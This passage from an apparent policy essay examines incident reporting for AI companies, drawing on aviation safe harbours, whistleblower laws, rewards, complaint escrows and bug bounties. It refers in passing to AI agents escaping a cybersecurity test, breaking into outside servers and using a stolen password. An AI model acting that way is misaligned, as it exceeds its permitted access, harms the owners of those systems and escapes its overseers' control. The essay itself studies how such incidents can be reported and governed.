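- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
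- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

Air traffic controllers have a separate programme. For everyone else, a recorded violation still matters because, under the five-year rule, it removes protection for the next violation.

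Eisenbraun predicted that NASA would receive several reports of an incident where one had been enough, because under the new terms everyone involved needed their own proof of filing. The total might then hold steady even if some people stopped reporting, so the count is a poor test of whether narrowing the immunity did any harm. The system is still running, so the change didn't destroy it.

### Denmark loses its reports and gets them back

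Danish pilots used to send occurrence reports to their regulator, the Civil Aviation Administration, without any protection from prosecution. In 1997 the country's freedom of information act forced the regulator to reveal what the reports contained. According to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of the regulator's directors (Christensen, 2007), airlines complained and the accident investigation board stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. In 1998 the regulator received half as many reports as in 1996.

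In 2001 the Danish parliament unanimously changed the law. Since that August, the law has required people to report and barred the authorities from disclosing the reports. Prosecutors can't use a report against the person who filed it. The public gets an annual summary with the names removed.

Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) describes an early rise of more than 75% in reports about flights. In 2002 the regulator received 3,617 reports, and about 24% of them concerned air traffic control, a kind of event that had previously gone unreported. By late March 2007 the total had reached 20,722, or about 3,700 a year, from a country with around 6,000 licence holders and 1,700 aircraft.

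The rise may be less impressive than it looks, because Denmark's paper gives no baseline year. If the baseline was the low level of 1998, a 75% increase would have returned flight reports to only about 88% of their 1996 level.

Individual categories are also hard to interpret. Reports of private pilots entering a runway without permission rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, after the regulator ran a campaign about the problem, then fell to 9 in 2006. Christensen sees a gradual improvement. But the campaign presumably also made people more willing to report at first, and some of the later decline could be due to them losing interest.

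### Which part of the bargain mattered?

| Change | Immunity | Confidentiality | Receiver | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US near-collision programme, about 1969 | Withdrawn | No known change | FAA | Fell sharply |
| US, 1976 | Offered before and after | Stronger | NASA replaced the FAA | Rose about tenfold |
| US, 1979 | Narrowed | Unchanged | NASA | System survived |
| Denmark, 1997 | None before or after | Lost | Regulator | Halved |
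| Denmark, 2001 | Added | Added | Regulator | Flight reports rose by over 75% |

The tenfold rise in reports in 1976 is better evidence that a trusted receiver matters than that immunity does. Eisenbraun treats the rise as apparent confirmation that immunity was critical, but the FAA had also offered to waive punishment in 1975, and hardly anyone reported. The larger changes in 1976 were that NASA received the reports and that pilots' own associations recommended the scheme. It is unclear how much of the rise was due to NASA's reputation and how much to the associations' support.

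The best evidence that immunity encourages reporting is the near-collision programme, which collapsed when the FAA took immunity away. But participants also had another reason to leave, because they thought the FAA was misusing their data. The evidence for confidentiality is clearer. When Danish pilots lost it in 1997, the number of reports halved, and a loss of immunity can't explain the drop because they had none to lose.

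Denmark's later success shows that a neutral receiver isn't always necessary. Reports still went to the regulator, but the law forbade it to disclose them. But the same law made reporting compulsory and covered new kinds of events, so it's unclear how much of the increase in reports came from the protection. The Danes may also have trusted their regulator more than American pilots trusted the FAA.

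None of these figures shows how many incidents occurred. The FAA warns users of the American database that NASA does not verify most reports, that many events go unreported, and that the data should generally not be used to measure trends.

### Filing as insurance

Bond's airline with the blank forms understood how immunity works. Suppose a suspension does 100 units of harm to a pilot, and the time needed to fill in a form is worth 0.1 units. If there is a 1% chance that the FAA will otherwise find out and suspend the pilot, filing prevents an average loss of 1 unit. The pilot should file whenever that chance is above 0.1%, even if the event was trivial. In the reporting threshold, immunity raises S, the cost of silence, without any fine for silence, because the FAA punishes only violators who did not file.

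Offering protection from punishment produces many reports, and one filed out of self-interest may still be useful. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, recalls clipping the corner of restricted airspace over California. Another radio call had drowned out the words that distinguish "you are cleared" from "remain clear". Accascina filed a report and got limited immunity, while NASA got an example of a misunderstanding that could recur under worse conditions. The reporting system's advisory committee judged in 1979 that 97% of the data was relevant to aviation safety. Relevance is a low standard, but the figure suggests that few people filed nonsense.

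AI companies could abuse this kind of protection more easily than pilots can. NASA's strip proves only that someone filed a report, so a vague report earns the same strip as a frank one. If the rules for AI were the same, a developer could have a model write a short notice after every test, saying that agents "may have contacted external systems". Suppose the developer sent 200 of these a year and three concerned real incidents. If triage costs 1 unit per report and a true report prevents 50 units of harm, the receiver would spend 200 units to prevent 150 units of harm. In practice it would prevent less, because the notices would not explain what had happened.

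The protection should therefore cover only what the company discloses, and only if it keeps the logs and answers follow-up questions. A company that reported only "external contact" would remain liable for a break-in it knew about and left out. For a voluntary scheme, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith.

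### Who could receive reports from AI companies?

NIST is the closest American equivalent to NASA, because it has technical expertise but does not fine anyone. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA already lists notifying the government as one of its ten voluntary practices, and Hoefer notes that the guidance creates channels for sending all three agencies information about incidents and near misses.

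Sharing the channel with an intelligence agency could deter some companies from reporting, and the White House task force is designing another process under an official from the Department of War. Pilots trusted NASA partly because the FAA had agreed not to ask for their names. NIST's lack of power would not protect companies that report to it if it had to pass their reports to the task force. The agency that receives reports also has to be free to publish findings that embarrass the government, as NASA did when it published its figures on near-collisions.

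Researchers have also proposed new reporting bodies. The Federation of American Scientists has suggested a voluntary federal hub for AI incidents, modelled partly on the aviation system. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, proposes sending reports to an independent body, such as an agency, a professional association or an oversight board, and making some of them compulsory. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) propose a centre that would pass outside researchers' findings to every affected developer, along with legal protection for good-faith research. Their proposal is the closest to the pilots' bargain because it protects individuals who don't profit from the flaw.

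The technology industry would rather run the exchange itself. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), drafted by contributors from companies including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Nvidia. The alliance has more than 120 member organisations, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's system as a model and promises confidential reports, blame-free analysis and a governing body that no single company controls.

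Members of SAFE would have to notify an affected organisation immediately and exposed customers within 72 hours, file a confidential report within four business days, and publish preliminary findings within 30 days. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, which lists these deadlines, points out that the draft offers no immunity and no independent holder of the data. Regulators and victims keep their legal rights, so a plaintiff could demand the records that a member had preserved for everyone's benefit. Companies that join would take on most of the duties pilots have but would not get the protection that pilots receive.

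Accascina objects in CircleID that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. Governments would take part only as "non-controlling observers", and the companies whose systems failed would help decide what the public learns. Accascina suggests keeping the reports confidential and publishing the lessons by default, as NASA does through its open database and safety bulletins.

AI developers would be harder to keep anonymous than pilots. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. If a bulletin described an unreleased model that escaped from a cybersecurity test, most people in the industry could guess whose it was. NASA's 72-hour target wouldn't work either, because investigators may need weeks to ask questions and study logs before they understand what an agent did. The organization receiving AI incident reports would have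 to keep the company's name until the investigation ended, so its promise of secrecy would need to be backed by law, as in Denmark.

### What a safe harbour should exclude

Aviation's exclusions are a sensible starting point, but some of them would have odd effects if lawmakers copied them word for word.

| Rule for pilots | Problem for AI companies | Possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| No protection for deliberate violations | The agent may act deliberately when nobody at the company meant any harm | Exclude cases where managers knowingly broke a safety rule |
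| No protection for crimes | Breaking into a server is usually a crime when a person does it | Exclude crimes by people, but not an agent's uninstructed actions |
| No protection for accidents | Harm may emerge months after the report | Exclude deaths and serious injuries, whenever they come to light |
| No violation in the past five years | A company that runs thousands of tests would soon lose its protection for good | Exclude a repeat of a failure that the company promised to fix |
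| Report within ten days | The company may not read its logs for months | Count from the first written report to a manager or safety team |

If NIST had to report every apparent computer crime to prosecutors and name the company, it would have to report most of the serious incidents of 2026, and the safe harbour would cover little except near misses. Referral should instead depend on what the company's staff intended and knew, which investigators can learn from messages and test plans.

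The safe harbour should not cover serious harm. In aviation, a separate board investigates accidents, and GovAI recommends independent investigations of the gravest AI incidents and near misses. The protection also should not replace any duty to report. The FAA states that filing with NASA does not excuse anyone from other required reports, and SAFE would also leave existing obligations in place. The Frontier Model Forum argues more generally that information sharing and incident reporting are distinct tools, and that a single mechanism for both will probably do neither well.

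The hardest exclusion to settle concerns lawsuits. The FAA's waiver covers only its own penalties, and a similar waiver for AI companies would leave them exposed to lawsuits. The hypothetical company described earlier would lose $2 million by reporting an incident, and $3 million plus a $1 million fine if it hid the incident and someone discovered it. Suppose the incident also broke the company's published safety framework, for another $1 million:

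- Without immunity, reporting costs $3 million and a discovered cover-up costs $5 million, so the company reports if the chance of discovery is above 60%.
- With immunity from the framework fine, reporting costs $2 million and the company reports above 40%.
- If the law also limited lawsuits, so that reporting cost only $500,000, the company would report above 10%.

Protection from lawsuits therefore does more to encourage reports, but it prevents victims from suing. A compromise would be to keep the report itself out of court while letting victims sue with other evidence. Similarly, the FAA can't use a pilot's report against the pilot but can act on what it learns elsewhere. But an AI company's victims often have no other evidence, so the law would have to give them a right to be told about the incident and to obtain the logs. That would bring back some of the legal risk, and therefore some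 of the reluctance to report.

No-fault compensation would be another way to pay victims. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares it with ordinary liability and with immunity granted in exchange for audits and disclosure. If a fund paid victims quickly without requiring proof of negligence, a candid report would do the company less damage. The industry would have to finance the fund, preferably with higher contributions from developers that have more incidents. Contributions based only on reported incidents would penalize companies for reporting, so an incident found by outsiders should raise a company's contribution considerably more than one it reports itself.

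### Does a pilot's protection suit a company?

Immunity can weaken a company's reasons to prevent incidents, though it probably doesn't weaken a pilot's. A pilot who ignores a warning may die in the crash, while a company that spends less on monitoring keeps the savings, and much of the harm may fall on strangers.

Full immunity for reporting can remove a company's financial incentive to prevent incidents. Suppose monitoring a test costs $300,000 and prevents an incident that would otherwise have a 50% chance of happening. If the company always reported its incidents and paid a $1 million fine for each, it would choose to monitor because that would save an average of $500,000 in fines. With full immunity, it would save money by skipping the monitoring and reporting any incident that occurred. A discount of up to 40% on the fine would keep monitoring worthwhile. Such a partial discount fits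 the theory of self-reporting, in which an offender who confesses still pays something.

Several organisations oppose broad protection on similar grounds. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on the group's draft, LawAI warns that companies have too little incentive to reduce risks if they don't expect to be liable, for example because of a new safe harbour. Insurance wouldn't solve this, because premiums would stop reflecting how dangerous a company's systems are. The Institute for Security and Technology wants liability for severe harms as a backstop, with "no blanket safe harbor". Neither objection rules out a narrow safe harbour that covers events without serious harm and leaves part of the penalty in place.

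Justin Philip Flores, a reader, raised a further objection in the comments on Accascina's article. Air traffic controllers can see a pilot's mistake without a report, but an AI regulator usually knows only what companies tell it. Immunity is worth little to a company that doesn't expect to get caught. If the chance of discovery is 1%, protection from a $1 million fine is worth only $10,000, which would not cover the cost of a good investigation. Flores also doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after a summer in which agents escaped. Accascina granted the point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record.

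Some protection may still be worth trying, because voluntary disclosure has been inconsistent and has sometimes exposed companies to scrutiny. OpenAI's notice to the EU about Hugging Face led to an inquiry. Herbosch and Bastians note that OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Australian breach. They want stronger incentives for voluntary reports and a broader reading of the legal duty to report. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.

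A trial makes sense because aviation never tested immunity, confidentiality and a new recipient for reports separately. Lawmakers could run one for two or three years, limited to near misses and incidents without serious harm. The engineers who ran a test would get full protection from official penalties, as pilots do, while their company would get only a discount on its fine. All participants could report to the same recipient under the same confidentiality rules, with the discount starting a year later for a randomly chosen half. Because there are so few frontier developers, the trial would need to include testing firms and businesses that deploy agents to produce useful evidence. It should also include inspections of participants' logs, because a company may file more reports only to gain more protection from penalties.

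## Protecting employees who report against their employer's interest

A regulator can promise not to punish an engineer, but the employer decides whether the engineer keeps their job. In the earlier comparison of reporters, an engineer whose career was at risk stayed silent even when certain that an incident had happened. Laws, rewards and reporting channels can reduce that risk or compensate for it, and each also changes how many false alarms employees raise.

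### What happens to people who speak up

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined alleged frauds at large US companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee said they were fired, quit under duress or lost significant responsibilities. Beri and Baker's figure for damaged careers is lower, at roughly half.

Both figures come from cases that became public. An engineer who tells a manager about a faulty sandbox and sees it fixed the same week leaves no lawsuit or newspaper story, so an ordinary internal report is probably much less risky. But employees also hear mostly about the public cases, and the risk they perceive keeps them quiet.

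Reassurance can make that perception worse. CFO describes an experiment by James Wainberg and Stephen Perreault, set in a hypothetical auditing firm, in which vivid promises of protection from retaliation made people think reporting was riskier. A policy that lists forbidden forms of retaliation reminds readers how a manager could punish them. Companies should probably keep such notices short and plain.

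Surveys of pilots provide a rare measure of how many people admit to withholding reports. *The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting* compares an online survey of 539 pilots based in Europe with an earlier survey in Australia. A just culture is a policy of not punishing staff for honest mistakes while still punishing recklessness.

| | European pilots | Australian pilots |
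|---|---|---|
| Trust their airline's just culture | 84% | 57% |
| Have withheld or under-reported safety information | 33% | 53% |

European law recognises just culture and Australian law did not recognise it in the same way, but according to the paper, it is unknown whether this explains the difference. The airlines, respondents and years also differed. The percentages are not reporting rates, because a pilot who kept quiet once in 20 years counts the same as one who does so every month.

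The European answers do show that trust isn't enough. 16% of those pilots did not say they trusted their airline. Even if all of them withheld information, at least another 17% of the sample trusted the airline and withheld information anyway. They may have been short of time or thought the event too trivial to write down, which stronger legal protection would not have changed.

### What the law offers AI staff

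| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees, but not contractors | People with a work connection to the company, and their relatives | Employees, and contractors in a later version |
| What they can report | Breaches of the law; for some employees, catastrophic risks | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of the law, and "substantial and specific" dangers |
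| Status | In force | Cover AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026 | Congress had not passed it by August 2026 |

SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against any employee who reports a breach of the law to the authorities. "Covered employees", a smaller group whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report dangers that break no law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the size of this group is unclear. It could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and a court may have to decide. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

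The danger must also be catastrophic in the same sense as in SB 53's reporting rules. Under the definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, all the harm must come from a single incident. LawAI observes that the law, read literally, doesn't protect someone who warns of 49 deaths. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to one person.

Any employee may report that a developer failed to disclose a critical safety incident, and can describe the incident in that report. But this protection depends on how the law defines an incident. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold, so an OpenAI employee who reported it to the state would have had to argue that they had reasonable cause to believe it did. A narrow definition therefore keeps events out of the record by excusing the company from reporting them and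 leaving its staff unsure whether they may report them instead.

According to the text on FindLaw, the law protects a covered employee who reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with power to investigate, but it does not list victims, journalists or outside evaluators. It also bars contracts that prevent the protected disclosures, but an ordinary confidentiality agreement could still stop an engineer from telling another company that an agent had entered its servers.

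Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation only has to show that the report was a contributing factor. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for independent reasons. This helps the employee in court, but the fine for retaliation is only $10,000, while other violations of the law carry fines of up to $1 million. Suppose an engineer has $2 million in shares and sees a 30% chance of losing them after a report. The expected loss is $600,000. A 50% chance of recovering 80% of the money in court would reduce it to $360,000, which is still more than most people would accept to report something they were unsure of.

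SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Whoever files a report gets monthly updates, and directors see the reports every quarter unless a report accuses them. LawAI points out that employees may use the channel in good faith, but the law forbids retaliation only if they had "reasonable cause" for their belief. Someone who follows the rules in reporting an honest but weak suspicion could therefore be identified and punished, and have no claim under this section.

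In the EU, people with a professional connection to an AI developer can report directly to the AI Office through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can send documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. This addresses the main weakness of anonymous reports, which is that investigators normally can't question the author. The AI Office must give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim. Until 2 August 2026, confidentiality was the main safeguard for people reporting breaches of the AI Act, because the EU's ban on retaliation did not automatically cover them.

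The United States has no federal whistleblower law for private AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The whistleblower bill would protect employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not interpreted it to require a catastrophe. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

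The bill would also bar companies from making staff agree in advance to settle such disputes in private arbitration, which keeps the facts from colleagues who might have had the same concern. AI companies have used contracts to keep people quiet. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticizing the company even without revealing secrets. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns.

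A company needs some confidentiality. Model weights and unpatched security flaws are dangerous in the wrong hands, and an engineer shouldn't publish either to prove a point. Non-disparagement terms are harder to defend because they restrict criticism of the company even when it reveals nothing sensitive.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026).

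The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

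Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a rule about sensitive information while raising a real concern, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this without seeing the messages and knowing how the company treated similar lapses by other staff.

The three fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, have made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. They have an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a measurement, but the fear is plausible even if OpenAI's account is correct. Colleagues who hear that people lost their jobs over the handling of information, but not which information, have to guess what is allowed, and cautious ones will avoid much that is permitted.

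A small change in the perceived risk of dismissal can have a large effect on reporting. Suppose losing the job would be a loss of 40 to an engineer, in the same units as before, and they see a 5% chance of it if they report. The expected loss from reporting is then 2. If silence about a real incident brings a loss of 5 and nothing else is at stake, they report when they are at least 40% sure the incident is real. If the dismissals raise the perceived chance to 15%, the expected loss from reporting becomes 6, which is more than the loss from silence, so they never report.

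SB 53 would probably not have settled the question for them. METR is a private organisation, so it is not among the recipients the law lists, although other laws might protect some conversations with it. SB 53 does require courts to consider the chilling effect on colleagues when deciding whether to grant a dismissed employee temporary relief, but only if the employee made a protected disclosure and brings a case under the law.

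A company that invites an outside evaluator could avoid much of this by stating in writing what named employees may tell the evaluator, with examples of what they may not. If it later dismisses one of those employees, an independent reviewer could read the messages and publish whether they support the stated reason. This would reveal few secrets and would reassure the remaining staff more than a general promise that they can speak freely.

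### Protection can attract false reports

An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work can gain from a law that makes it hard to dismiss whistleblowers. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider tested this in *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), using a laboratory game between an employer who may break the law, an employee who may report it and a prosecutor who decides whether to investigate. Less productive employees had reason to fear dismissal whether or not the employer had broken the law.

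An experiment compared two kinds of whistleblower protection. Belief-based protection was easy to get because it did not require the accusation to be correct, while fact-based protection required evidence of actual misconduct. Belief-based protection produced more true reports but also more fraudulent ones. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate, so employers were less deterred from misconduct. These problems were smaller with fact-based protection.

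An increase in true reports can lead to fewer investigations. Suppose a full investigation costs the receiver 15 and confirming a real incident is worth 50. An investigation is then worthwhile if the report has more than a 30% chance of being true.

| Protection | Reports | True reports | Share true | Net value of investigating all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 60% | 150 |
| Fact-based | 16 | 9 | 56% | 210 |
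| Belief-based | 50 | 12 | 24% | −150 |

Belief-based protection doubles the number of true reports, but a receiver who can't tell true reports from false ones would do better to investigate none. If triage can remove half of the false reports with little effort, the share of true reports rises to about 39% and investigating becomes worthwhile again.

SB 53 and the federal bill both use a reasonable-belief standard, which is probably the right choice for AI incidents because many of the events worth reporting are doubtful. The engineer who loses 20 by reporting without protection might lose only 2 with it. If staying silent about a real incident means a loss of 5, the engineer reports under belief-based protection when at least 40% sure. Under fact-based protection, the engineer loses 2 if right and 20 if wrong, and so must be at least 87% sure. An employee who saw a manager delete a log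 would still report, but one who saw an unexplained connection to an outside server would stay silent.

It may be better to protect employees on the condition that they truthfully described what they saw. Investigators can check the logs to see whether a reported connection existed, even when nobody can yet say whether the agent broke in. An engineer who reported a real connection that turned out to be harmless would keep their protection, and one who invented the connection would lose it. This condition would not work if the company deleted the logs or never kept any, so the employee should then get the benefit of the doubt.

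### Rewards for insiders

Money can compensate for a damaged career. The False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, pays whistleblowers 15% to 30% of what their lawsuits recover. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties when these exceed $1 million.

Rewards seem to encourage employees to report. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the False Claims Act often applies because the government pays many of the bills, and 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, but US appeal courts have sometimes made False Claims Act payments more or less generous in their own regions, which allows a cleaner comparison. In data on more than 5,000 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012, better financial incentives led to more lawsuits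 and a larger share of lawsuits ending in settlements, which suggests that the money did not mainly attract weak claims.

Research by Call and colleagues on financial misrepresentation, cited by VoxEU, found that cases with a whistleblower start sooner and end in higher penalties, and that convicted executives in them spend longer in prison. This may be partly because people are more willing to report flagrant frauds.

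Laboratory experiments consistently find that incentives increase reporting, though not all find that rewards are necessary. *Whistleblowing* (Schmolke and Utikal, 2016) found that fines for silent insiders, rewards and even simple commands all made people more likely to report. A command costs little and attracts nobody hoping for a payout, so every developer should tell its staff plainly that it expects them to report. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017), financial rewards increased reporting and did little to displace people's motives to gain approval or avoid disapproval from others.

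Rewards can backfire when the report hurts a colleague. In an experiment on absence from work, 15% of participants reported absent colleagues to the government without payment, and 10% did when offered money. When the organisers guaranteed that no report would reach the government, payment raised the share who reported from 6% to 12%. Participants seem to have disliked being paid to harm someone they worked with. An AI engineer whose report would embarrass friends may feel the same, and might prefer protection to a reward.

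Opponents of rewards mainly fear invented accusations. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, write that these have not been a major problem in several US programmes. The evidence comes partly from the agencies that run the programmes and would not include undetected fabrications. Their model explains why rewards can work despite the risk of false reports. It combines the reward with a penalty for lying, and allows for courts misjudging both the company and the whistleblower.

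A simplified version shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a court upholds 80% of true accusations and 10% of false ones, and anyone who loses pays a penalty. Only guilty companies retaliate, which costs the employee 20. With a reward of 30 and a penalty of 5:

- An honest employee expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 5 − 20 = 3, and reports.
- A liar expects 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 5 = −1.5, and stays quiet.

If retaliation costs 100 instead, the reward has to be much larger. With a reward of 150, the honest employee reports again, but so does the liar, who now expects to gain 10.5. Raising the penalty to 20 stops the liar without deterring the honest employee. This matches a central result of the full model, that more severe retaliation calls for larger rewards and tougher penalties for lying.

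The courts' accuracy matters even more. Suppose retaliation costs 20 again, but the court upholds only 60% of true accusations and 40% of false ones. With the original reward and penalty, the honest employee expects to lose 4 and the liar expects to gain 9, so the scheme attracts only false accusations. Buccirossi and colleagues find that improving the courts' accuracy is the only helpful change whose sole drawback is its cost. Demanding more proof is no substitute, because too strict a standard stops honest people from reporting, while too lax a standard encourages everyone to accuse. For AI incidents, accuracy depends heavily on the logs, so a regulator should be able to secure them before it offers rewards.

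In the model, senior managers who are involved in the wrongdoing can pay for the silence of an employee who reports internally. Buccirossi and colleagues therefore advise against making employees report to the company first. An engineer will usually get a faulty sandbox fixed sooner by telling the company, but should be free to report outside it first.

The US reward formula would work poorly under AI laws. With SB 53's $1 million maximum fine, a programme like the SEC's would pay nothing for a single violation. Even a 30% reward would be at most $300,000, far less than the value of the shares Kokotajlo put at risk. Under the EU AI Act, 10% of the earlier example's $600 million maximum fine would be $60 million. A reward that large could tempt employees to report almost anything, or to wait while a small incident grew into a large one.

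A fund that replaced lost salary and shares would be a better fit. It would pay only people who had suffered for reporting, and it would reduce the financial risk of reporting an event whether or not a fine followed. Someone about to be fired for poor work might still file a report to claim on the fund, so the fund would need the same test of whether they had truthfully described what they saw.

### When the company could guess who reported

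Confidentiality and anonymity protect a reporter only if several people could have written the report. If only two engineers ran a test, their manager can work out who reported it without seeing a name. Two proposals from law and economics deal with this problem.

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes letting people deposit a complaint with a trusted intermediary, who releases it only when someone else makes a matching one. Someone afraid to be the first to complain can then act without taking that risk. The deposit also records the date and content of the complaint, which makes it harder to accuse the second complainant of copying the first.

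Suppose an engineer has a 5% chance of reporting an incident directly, but a 30% chance of depositing a complaint because this feels much safer. An escrow that needs two complaints then gives these results:

| Engineers who saw the incident | Chance that someone reports directly | Chance that the escrow releases a report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 23% | 47% |

The escrow helps people who wrongly think they are alone, but it can't help someone who is the only person with a concern. It also filters out some false alarms, since two people are less likely than one to invent the same event, unless they plan it together. But two engineers who misread the same log entry provide little more evidence than one.

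Complaint escrows, which hold a complaint until someone files a matching one, were designed for accusations against a person, such as sexual harassment, which can be matched by the name of the accused. Complaints about an AI incident would need to match on the model, the test and the approximate date. Delay is a larger problem, because an agent may still be inside someone's server while the escrow holds the first complaint. The employee who filed it should therefore be able to release it at any time, and the intermediary should advise them to do so if anyone is in danger.

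*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) studies how the threat of retaliation can silence even a single witness. Suppose a manager threatens, openly or by implication, to punish an engineer if the regulator inspects. If the regulator inspects only after a report, an inspection reveals that the engineer reported. The engineer therefore stays silent, and the regulator never inspects. To protect its source, the regulator has to make its response partly random, so that an inspection no longer proves that the engineer reported.

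Suppose the manager thinks beforehand that there is a 10% chance the engineer has reported. How suspicious an inspection makes the manager depends on the regulator's policy:

| Chance of inspection after a report | Chance without a report | Manager's suspicion after an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 60% | 20% | 25% |
| 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 100% | 50% | 18% |

The second and third policies give the engineer the same cover because, under both, an inspection is three times as likely after a report as without one. This follows the paper's practical advice to first make people feel safe enough to complain, and then increase enforcement without making an inspection stronger evidence that someone reported.

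The second policy deliberately ignores 40% of reports, which would be hard to defend if one of those reports concerned an escaped agent. The last policy investigates every report and hides the reporter's identity better than the others, but it needs many more random inspections. A regulator could probably manage them, since there are only about five frontier labs to watch. The inspectors would have to request the same broad set of records every time. If they went straight to the log of one test on one afternoon, the manager would know who had reported it, even if the inspection schedule was random.

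### When the reporter also gains

Some people benefit from raising an alarm. A researcher may gain standing among colleagues who worry about safety, or publicity before starting a new organisation. An employee negotiating severance gains leverage, and one who expects to be dismissed gains legal protection. Such an employee may also have a grievance because managers ignored a real danger.

A receiver can account for such motives by changing the order in which it reads reports. Suppose 5% of suspicious events are real incidents, and employees report 40% of the real ones. Employees with nothing to gain also report 1% of the harmless events, and employees in a dispute with the company report 5% of them. A report from the first group then has a 68% chance of being true, and one from the second about 30%. Both are far above the 2% threshold from the earlier examples, so both deserve an initial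 review. If the receiver has time for only one that day, it should choose the report from the first group, other things being equal.

To avoid singling anyone out, the form could include the same questions about rewards, disputes and plans to publish for every reporter, with a note that the answers don't affect eligibility. The first reviewer should see the facts before those answers. If a report claims that an agent used a stolen password, the reviewer can check the logs, whatever the reporter's motive. Motive deserves more weight when the report depends on judgement, for example about how close an event came to disaster. In those cases, a second reviewer could rate the severity from the logs without reading the reporter's description.

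The timing of a report is also useful evidence, but it is easy to misread. An employee who reports the day after a bad performance review may be trying to avoid dismissal, or the review may have been retaliation for concerns the employee had already raised in conversation. Dated notes or a complaint in escrow can show whether the concerns or the review came first, which protects both honest employees and employers facing invented claims.

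The receiver should also investigate the incident separately from the employment dispute. SB 53 lets a court temporarily block a dismissal but still allows the developer to discipline an employee for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim. An employee who is bad at their job, or who filed a report to save it, may still have found a real incident, such as an agent in someone else's server. If investigators wait for the employment case to finish, the company may delete the logs first.

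## Paying outsiders for reports without buying false ones

Outside researchers have no job at the company to lose, but they need a reason to spend weeks looking for its mistakes, and a bug bounty gives them one. The company publishes a price for each level of severity and a scope, which lists the products and types of flaw it will pay for. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) describes how a researcher submits a report, reviewers check it, the company fixes the flaw, and the researcher gets paid. Only the first valid report of a flaw earns anything, and later ones count as duplicates. Many companies hire a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to receive and triage the reports.

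A program that pays only for confirmed flaws can still attract false reports, because a guess takes almost no effort to submit and might earn a reward. Somebody still has to triage every report.

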